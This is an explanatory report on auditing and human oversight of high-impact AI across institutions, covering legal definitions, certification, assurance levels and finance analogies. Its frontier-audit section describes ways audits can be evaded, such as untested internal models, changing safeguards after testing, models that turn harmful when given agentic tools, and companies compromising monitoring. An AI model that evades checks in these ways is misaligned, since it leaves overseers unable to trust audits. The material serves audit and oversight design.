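# Auditing and Human Oversight of High-Impact AI Across Many Institutions

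## What high-impact AI is, and what it means to audit and oversee it

High-impact AI is artificial intelligence whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal, material or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Public agencies use it to decide who receives benefits, hospitals to read scans, banks to assess borrowers and employers to sort applicants. Laws and official guidance on high-impact AI rely heavily on two safeguards, audits and human oversight. An audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported finding. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an AI system. Specialists disagree about whether either safeguard can work across thousands of institutions.

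Suppose a national agency that pays housing benefit buys a tool that scores how likely each claim is to be mistaken or fraudulent. The software company that developed the tool is the provider, and the agency that uses it is the deployer. Claims with high scores go to a caseworker, the reviewer, who can ask for papers, clear the claim or stop the payment. An auditor from inside or outside the agency may examine the tool and how caseworkers use it. A certifier may have stated in writing, before the sale, that the tool meets some standard. A regulator enforces the law on the others. The claimant may not learn about the score until the rent money fails to arrive, and may never learn about it at all.

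### Three legal tests

Whether the housing-benefit tool counts as high-impact depends on where the agency is. The US test is based on how much a decision relies on the system's output, the EU test on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and the South Korean test on the field of use and then on how serious the effect is.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the test for US federal agencies. Under this memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, known as M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that has a significant, binding, material or legal effect on any of six things, including civil rights, access to housing or credit, access to critical government services, and human health and safety. The memorandum also lists purposes for which agencies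 must presume AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision or action. Two of them cover the housing-benefit tool's work, namely decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and the detection of fraudulent use of government services.

Involving a caseworker does not take the tool out of scope, because under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Whether this use is high-impact depends on how much weight the score carries in the decision. If a high score freezes the payment until the claimant replies, the score is plainly the principal basis for the freeze. If caseworkers read every file anyway, and the score is one of ten lines on a page, the agency can argue that it is not. An official who takes that view must put it in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. This leaves a record, but the agency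 is still judging its own tool. A program that only applies rules written by people, such as "flag any two claims from one address", is not AI under the memorandum, even though it could stop the same payment.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "high-risk" for two groups of systems. The first is AI in products such as toys and medical devices, for which other EU law already requires a third-party check before sale. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out these uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The entry on public benefits, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems intended for public authorities, or others acting for them, to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.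 The next entry, on credit scoring, has an exception for detecting financial fraud, but the benefits entry does not, so calling the housing-benefit tool a fraud detector does not by itself exempt it from the law. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance on the Act interprets the benefits entry to include systems that determine whether people are legitimately entitled to what they receive.

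A very similar tool can still fall outside the high-risk category if its intended purpose is different. According to the European Commission, a system that only recommends which office or official should assess an application is outside the category because it does not evaluate the applicant. A provider that sold the scoring model as a way to send difficult claims to senior staff could at least argue that the same reasoning applies, though the claimant might notice no difference. The Act also exempts some listed systems that meet certain conditions, but never those that profile individuals, according to *High risk AI systems* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A tool that scores claimants very probably profiles them. The rules for Annex III uses are not yet binding, and *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm William Fry, gives 2 December 2027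 as the new date from which they apply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree have been in force since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that are used in one of the listed areas. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loan assessment and decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service. The housing-benefit tool falls in the last of these areas, so it passes the first step. In the second step, the assessor weighs how essential the right at stake is and how much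 the system increases the risk to it, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025).

Human involvement counts at this second step, unlike under the American rule. A Seoul lawyer explains that software that corrects spelling in job applications only helps a person judge, whereas software that ranks the applicants in effect chooses who drops out (정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*). If the official copies the ranking, the lawyer says, a human name in the approval box will hardly help the company. Approval without real review may even hurt it, because it leaves a record that the human part was a formality. The company must make this assessment itself before launch, and can then ask the science ministry to confirm it.

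The Korean wording has also left a different kind of gap. The Act places its duties on businesses that develop or "provide" AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned at a November 2026 seminar that a lender that builds its own screening model could say it provides loans, not AI. On that reading, the lender would not have to tell applicants that a machine had assessed them, and applicants who do not know this can hardly contest the result. Kang said the law should rule out this argument, but did not say that such lenders are exempt.

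Enforcement is light for now. The ministry will wait at least a year before imposing fines. It will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The ministry is also rewriting its guidelines on what counts as high-impact. 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target date for the new guidelines and mid-2027 as the latest.

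### Audit, certification and monitoring

People often use the terms for checking AI interchangeably, so a buyer can think a tool has passed a test that nobody ran. Assurance, the broadest term, covers all the activities that give others justified confidence in a system, including testing, audit and certification. In an audit of a housing-benefit tool, the auditor might check whether it flags disabled claimants more often than other people with equally sound claims, and would report the findings and how they were reached.

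Certification is a third party's written statement that a system, a process or an organisation meets a standard. An accurate certificate can still be of little use to an agency, for instance if it covers the provider's management procedures and the agency wants to know about error rates. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. In EU law, conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it, and a notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments.

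A certificate describes a system as it was on a particular date, usually before the agency's caseworkers had used it. Local evaluation fills part of that gap because the agency tests the tool on its own claims and in its own workflow. In post-deployment monitoring, the agency would track each month how many flagged claims turned out to be valid, how long claimants waited, and whether either figure was getting worse.

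The value of an audit also depends on who does it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes internal auditors as useful for improving a product during development. But outsiders tend not to regard them as independent, and their findings are rarely shared outside the organization. External auditors have more credibility, but they may arrive after launch, when a fault has been harming people for months and takes longer to fix.

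Neither kind is of much use for a system that left no usable records. A system is auditable if it and its records let an auditor establish what it did, why, and how well. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability, the degree to which people can follow a model's reasoning, because an auditor can test an opaque model against a standard if the surrounding evidence exists. For the housing-benefit tool, that evidence would consist of five things.

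- **Access.** The auditor needs the model itself, or at least a way to submit test claims and see the scores. M-25-21 anticipates agencies that cannot see a vendor's code, and tells them to query the service or give the vendor test data to run.
- **Logs.** For each claim these should show the score, the version of the model, what the caseworker saw, and what the caseworker then did.
- **Documentation.** This covers the tool's purpose, its training data and its known limits. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat such paperwork as slow and optional.
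- **Test data.** The auditor needs claims for which the right answer is known. Agencies mostly investigate the claims that a tool has flagged, so they can count false alarms but not the bad claims that slipped through. Someone has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims as well.
- **Criteria.** Without a stated standard, two competent auditors can look at the same figures and reach opposite findings.

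The last item has caused trouble. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported racial bias because, among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores far more often than white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both measures. Somebody therefore has to choose between the measures before the audit starts.

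### Forms of human oversight

An audit examines a system from outside its daily work, while oversight happens within that work or close to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. An agency cannot meet this demanding standard just by showing that a caseworker signed every decision.

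Oversight takes several forms, and the housing-benefit agency could use any or all of them. In the most familiar form, no payment stops until a caseworker has read the file and agreed. In the second, the tool stops payments by itself while a supervisor watches its decisions and steps in when something looks wrong. In the third, managers govern the system as a whole by studying the totals, changing the threshold for a flag, ordering retraining or withdrawing the tool. Gaube and colleagues group the first two as real-time oversight. They divide the third into systemic oversight, which corrects the system or the work around it, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts.

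These forms catch different errors. A caseworker who sees one file at a time can spot that a claimant's income was entered twice, but not that the tool flags one district three times as often as its neighbour. A manager who sees the totals can notice that pattern, but too late for people whose payments have already stopped. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the Korean parliament's research service quoted by 김, points out that when AI carries out tasks by itself, a check afterwards may come when the damage is done, while human approval at every step removes much of the reason for using AI. Jeong proposes deciding in advance which tasks must wait for human approval.

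The AI Act is unusually specific about what an overseer needs. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must deliver a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
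- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

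Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 14 describes it as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The duty concerns awareness of this tendency, so a provider could meet it with a warning in the manual, and the caseworker could read the warning and still keep following the tool's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act puts the burden mainly on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. In the housing-benefit case, the provider designs the screen, but the agency decides how many files a caseworker must clear in a morning. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave the overseer responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it, while everyone else believes that a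 human is in control.

### Why scale is a problem of its own

A single agency with one tool, a patient auditor and well-trained caseworkers might manage all this. Much of the difficulty comes from scale. Once a model is running, scoring another claim costs almost nothing, but a caseworker needs as long to read each new file as the last. An agency that requires human approval for every decision must therefore hire more caseworkers as its software handles more claims, limit what the software does, or give caseworkers so little time per file that their approval means very little.

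The systems also keep changing after approval. A provider may release a new version. Even if the software stays the same, the conditions around it can change, as when rents rise, the rules for a benefit change, or a recession brings in claimants unlike those in the training data. This is drift, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes that can make a system less accurate over time. M-25-21 uses the term "significant modification" for an update or a change of context that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. So an audit finding can become outdated even if nobody changes the code, and readers can't tell from the audit report when that happens.

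Institutions also differ in their ability to evaluate AI. A national agency can employ statisticians to test a tool, while a small municipality that buys the same product may have nobody who can interpret the test results. The municipality cannot simply rely on the agency's findings, because its claimants, records and working habits differ. Yet the American and Korean rules both let the organisation that wants to use or sell a system decide initially whether it is high-impact.

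There are four views on what to do about this. The first is that independent auditors and certifiers can check all high-impact systems if the law gives them access and there are enough competent firms. The second is that each institution must check its own systems, because that is the only place anyone can test a tool on the people and work it will affect. The third is that software must do most of the monitoring, because no human workforce can keep up with the volume of decisions. The fourth is that the oversight and audits now required give false assurance by letting harmful systems pass as safe because a person signed off or a certificate exists.

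## The view that independent auditors and certifiers can cover the field

Supporters of outside auditing point to fields that already rely on it. Investors who have never seen a company's books buy its shares because an accounting firm has examined the books. Banks give customer data to software suppliers partly because a certifier has reviewed the suppliers' security. Both practices needed written standards, a legal duty or commercial reason to meet them, and auditors whose competence someone had checked. Supporters argue that AI lacks these things mainly because it is new, and that outside auditing can spread once they exist.

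*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed version of the case, drawing on several precedents. Approval of medicines before sale became mandatory in the United States only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. Aviation leaders pushed for a federal law in 1926 because they thought the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without safety standards. Manufacturers of consumer goods paid Underwriters Laboratories to test their products because buyers avoided goods that lacked a trusted mark. Medicines and aviation are looser precedents than product testing because the government does much of the approving in those fields, but all three show how demand for outside checks can arise.

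Certification of management systems has also grown very large. Global STD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reports 96,709 valid certificates worldwide for ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security. ISO 9001, the older standard for managing quality, had about 1.47 million.

The argument most relevant to scale is that many institutions can rely on the same audit. Few municipalities or hospitals could evaluate an advanced AI model themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that once a competent auditor has examined the model, agencies and businesses can share that assessment instead of each attempting their own.

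### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best available. Their proposal covers companies that develop such systems, mainly those that keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. It leaves out companies that only deploy other people's systems. If the housing-benefit tool ran on a frontier model, the audit would cover the model's developer but not the agency. If the tool were a small model that a contractor had trained on old claims, the audit would not cover it. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings also need their own assessments, but argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

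The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an error that harms a third party; theft of models and data, or tampering with them; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, they would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

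They would also audit the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor tests the flagship product while a riskier version, perhaps one for internal use, goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the test, so the system in use no longer matches the one that passed.
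- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes harmful when engineers connect it to other software and let it act over many steps.
- The public product is secure but the weights are easy to steal, and a thief can run them without any of the safeguards.

An auditor needs to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews and decision records help the auditor judge how far to trust the other documents.

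### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor would state the level in the report to tell readers which kinds of error remained possible.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), auditors study one system. They can query several versions of the model, switch some safety filters on and off, and read a limited amount of internal material about it. This is enough to discover that a model can write working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict a stated policy. But the auditors take most of the company's statements on trust and would probably miss a system it had not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

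AAL-2, moderate assurance, requires that auditors have partial access to the internals of several important systems and be free to remove every safeguard. They also see samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, records of past incidents and minutes of decisions, and they interview staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but they can miss problems in whatever they did not sample, and they assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

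At AAL-3, a high level of assurance, auditors need full access to all models, the training data and internal communications about safety, plus the authority to examine anything else. They follow training runs and releases as they happen, and their conclusions lapse when something important changes. They would detect most concealment, but might miss it if a company had compromised the monitoring tools themselves.

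AAL-4, very high assurance, is based on the assumption that a company with great resources may be trying to cheat. It calls for tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, short-notice building inspections, and the destruction of sample hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

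| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | Who audits | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | One organisation or a small team | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Accredited evaluators, with specialists where needed | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
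| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level can reliably expose deliberate deception, so the first audits under the proposal would be better evidence against carelessness than against dishonesty. A frontier developer can easily pay $300,000 for an audit, but few municipalities could pay that to check one tool. The case for relying on independent auditors therefore depends heavily on institutions sharing audits.

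### What has to happen first

To cover the field, independent auditors and certifiers would need agreed criteria, and no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed set yet exists for frontier AI. The criteria would also have to keep changing, because AI capabilities can change within months and a company that knows a fixed test in advance can prepare for it instead of reducing the risk. Standards bodies take years to revise their standards.

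Another condition is that the number of auditors grows quickly without their quality falling. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with a basic tier and specialist endorsements, for example in cybersecurity or biosecurity. They suggest training academics, including graduate students, because universities have many people with many of the right technical skills. Big accounting firms could work with small specialist evaluators, provided that one lead auditor is responsible for the whole result. Auditors may also need some legal protection, because a small firm that publishes a damaging finding in good faith could be sued for far more than its fee, and might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

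Somebody must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. It could also have one auditor repeat another's audit with the same access and compare the results.

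Finally, companies need a reason to buy audits. A law can require them, as New York City's does for bias in hiring tools. Brundage and colleagues would start with government purchasing, especially in health and defence, and they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. They also warn that demanding more audits than competent people can perform encourages corner-cutting.

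The White House has since created some demand for auditors. President Trump and six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The accord is nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies had four weeks to find auditors, and the hiring deadline falls before the control standards are due. An auditor who starts work on 1 January may therefore have to audit against the company's own policies.

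### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations that are not frontier developers can already buy a more modest form of outside assurance, certification to ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 international standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk controls and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Both providers and deployers can apply, including the housing-benefit agency and its software supplier.

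NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor of certifiers, reproduces the rules that certifiers must follow. Certification goes through five steps:

1. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment. They judge whether the organisation is ready and write a report.
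2. In stage 2, they check whether the organisation follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work and sample the records.
3. People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The organisation must first correct any major failure to meet the standard. If the certifier cannot verify the correction within six months, it has to repeat stage 2.
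4. The auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, the first time within 12 months of the decision. These visits need not cover the whole system.
5. In the third year, before the certificate expires, the auditors examine the management system as a whole again. If it passes, a new three-year cycle begins.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. It supplements the general rules for certifying management systems and is for use by certifiers and the accreditors who assess them (ISO, 2025). In the text NABCB reproduces, each auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work with AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training, plus recent practice, which can be as little as ten days of auditing. The team as a whole must know the client's industry and the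 kind of AI it uses. These requirements are low enough for certifiers to train people quickly, but a year of work with AI is little preparation for judging a complicated model.

The standard also had to allow for a shortage of experienced auditors. A team leader normally needs to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits count instead.

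The certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular output is right. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, an article from Canada's national standards council, contrasts the standard's approach with assessing a single tool. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Under the general rules, a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

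Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for example, obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A benefits agency that used Textract to read tenancy agreements could reasonably conclude that Amazon has a working process for managing AI risks, but it could not tell from the certificate or the audit how often Textract misreads a rent figure or what happens to the tenant when it does.

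The certificate still has some value. The auditors have to confirm that the organisation has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, and a supplier with clear responsibilities and orderly records is easier to audit in more depth later. But much of the evidence is about paperwork and process. A client may tell the certifier that source code or raw data is too sensitive to show, and the certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without it.

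### How many certifiers and certificates exist

There seems to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The ISO survey figures for 2024 that Global STD reproduces do not list the standard.

The number of accredited certifiers is also uncertain because each country's accreditor keeps its own list and several certifiers appear on more than one. Canada's accreditor approved its first, MHM Advisory, in 2025, as Sartoretto reports. DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars have announced accreditation from the American accreditor ANAB. BSI holds accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes its accredited service. Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026) reports that the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers by September 2026. Together,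 these sources name at least seven accredited certifiers, and there are probably more.

Several of the certifiers are large international firms that already certify other management systems, which supports the claim that the field can grow quickly. This is weaker evidence that enough people can examine the AI systems themselves, because ISO/IEC 42001 certification mostly draws on the skills of management auditors. EU law creates a separate bottleneck by requiring notified bodies to approve certain high-risk products.

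### The British plan to build a profession

The UK has the most detailed public plan for an assurance market. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in that market, with about 12,500 employees and a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024. It projects that gross value added will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, or growth of roughly 30% a year.

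The 524 companies include sellers of assurance tools and firms that help clients with their own assurance, so there are fewer independent auditors than that. The government acknowledges that third-party assurance providers are a relatively small part of the market. The average company has about 24 employees working in assurance. Quality is also uncertain. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. It also notes that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditor.

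The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It decided to begin with individuals. Firms offer such different services that a common test would be hard to write, and few technical standards exist for an accreditor to apply. Certifying a process, such as a bias audit, would be slow and expensive for small firms, and might wrongly suggest that experts agree on how to do one. Individual practitioners need some of the same knowledge wherever they work, and employers already complain that they cannot find people who combine machine learning, law and governance.

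Under the roadmap, a consortium of professional and standards bodies is to spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, helping to develop a skills framework, and mapping what information auditors need from clients. Only then can it work towards a certification or registration scheme, perhaps beginning with auditors. If the consortium kept to its timetable, it would have produced these preparatory documents by late 2026 but certified no auditors. The mapping may prove the most useful of the three, because assurance firms report that clients often refuse to share information an audit requires, either to protect trade secrets or because they do not know what they can safely disclose.

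### How well audit works in finance

Finance is the best test of the analogy because it has had accounting rules, compulsory audits and an inspector of auditors all in place for more than two decades. The inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reviews a selection of audits every year and publishes the results. Its headline deficiency figure (Part I.A of the inspection report) covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

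The combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It fell to 8% in 2025, according to the latest PCAOB reports, published in August 2026. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports much higher rates for the next two firms, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. The rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits in their 2025 selection, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

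A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are false. The PCAOB (2026) says this in its report on Deloitte, which found three deficient audits among the 64 reviewed. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit industry's view, cautions that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, so the deficiency rates cannot be applied directly to audits in general.

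The fall to 8% may not be entirely real. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questions the figure in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Ernst & Young went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three in a single year, and Kramer puts the odds of that drop occurring by chance at 1 in 6,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the Commission to remove findings, but calls this speculation, since the process is confidential.

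Enforcement weakened over the same period. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary actions over audits before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The actions completed before the chair left accounted for over 98% of the year's penalties in such cases by value.

Finance shows that outside audits can reach thousands of organisations and handle their confidential information. It also shows that standards, legal duties and accredited firms are not enough to ensure good audits. In 2023 nearly half of the inspected audits lacked sufficient evidence, even though financial auditing has far more settled rules than AI auditing. The gap in audit quality between the largest firms and the rest matters for AI, because rapid growth would bring in many small, new auditors. The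 public knows these failure rates only because an inspector reopens the files. AI auditing has no equivalent inspector, so its failure rate is unknown.

### When the client pays the auditor

The oldest objection to private auditing is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts proved fraudulent, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Evaluators of frontier AI depend on their clients for access as well as money, and a developer can refuse access to an evaluator whose last report it disliked.

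One reply is to forbid auditors from selling other services to the same client. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management for the organisations they certify. It also bars them from carrying out those organisations' internal audits, even under the name "inspection". An auditor under these rules has no lucrative consulting contract to protect and does not grade its own advice, but the client still pays it for the audit.

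Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few frontier companies. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House Accord, for equal fees, would receive about 17% from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with plenty of other business. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the client.

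The audited company still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues concede that a fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result is not enough, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on that result. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They call for urgent research on how to arrange this, with progress by the end of 2026.

The other reply is to give the most sensitive tests to public auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested frontier models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Government testers do not depend on developers' fees, and they can work with classified information about weapons that a private firm may not be allowed to see. But governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and Brundage and colleagues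 worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. They would leave most auditing to private firms under public supervision, with governments directly involved at the highest level of assurance.

Public bodies also have conflicts of interest. Kramer notes that the PCAOB's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the Commission's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young, the firm with the steepest fall in deficiencies. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about their former employer, but does not accuse them of interfering. Public testing of AI is also narrow so far. The UK roadmap describes the AI Security Institute as focused on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations that developers carry out, rather than on assurance across the whole AI supply chain. A council with doubts about its benefits software would therefore have to look elsewhere for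 assurance.

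## The view that each institution should check its own systems

A council in that position still has staff who know its claimants and working habits better than any outside tester. Supporters of self-checking argue that this knowledge matters most, because the harm an AI system does depends on the data, people and procedures around it.

Suppose a US federal agency buys a tool that ranks people on disability benefits by how likely they are to have recovered, so that staff can review the most likely cases first. One office phones the people ranked highest, while another sends them a letter giving them 30 days to submit new medical evidence, which some are too ill to do. A test of the model alone could give the same error rate for both offices. The tool also treats a long gap in someone's medical records as a sign of recovery. Staff in a rural office know that the only specialist in the district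 retired two years ago, so a gap there is weak evidence of recovery.

There is also a practical argument for having each institution check its own systems. Federal agencies reported more than 2,000 AI uses in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to estimating veterans' risk of suicide. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain why the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defers to the agencies. OMB's one technical office could not oversee thousands of uses and is unlikely to employ experts in every field involved. A health department, by contrast, already has clinicians who can judge a medical tool. Friedler worked on the 2024 version of the policy, so this explanation comes partly from someone involved in designing it.

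When deployers must check their own systems, the number of institutions doing checks also grows with adoption. A hospital that buys a triage tool takes on the job of checking it, whereas a central inspectorate gets one more system to inspect and no extra inspectors. Deployers can also fix the problems they find. An outside auditor who discovers the problem with rural claims writes a report, but the agency can change the letter or switch off the tool the same afternoon.

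Even agencies that share a tool may need separate checks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must now share AI models built for it across government. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes a warning from Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that staff will use a model reviewed for one mission on another, where the privacy and civil rights analysis might be entirely different. If so, institutions can share an audit of the model, but each still needs to audit its own use of it.

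### Before the tool goes into use

Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, turns this view into rules. It gave agencies until April 2026 to implement seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The practices apply to the disability tool if its ranking is the main reason staff reopen one file and not another.

The first step is to test the system and plan how to reduce its risks. The disability agency might draw 600 claims at random, have experienced medical reviewers decide each one without seeing its rank, and compare the results. If the sample includes enough rural claims, the comparison should reveal the problem with missing records. The seller may keep its code secret, but a companion memorandum on purchasing requires contracts that let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system, according to the National Law Review. The 2024 policy also said that testing should take account of the people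 who operate a system, but M-25-21 refers only to expected real-world outcomes. An agency could therefore test the ranking thoroughly without ever looking at the letters.

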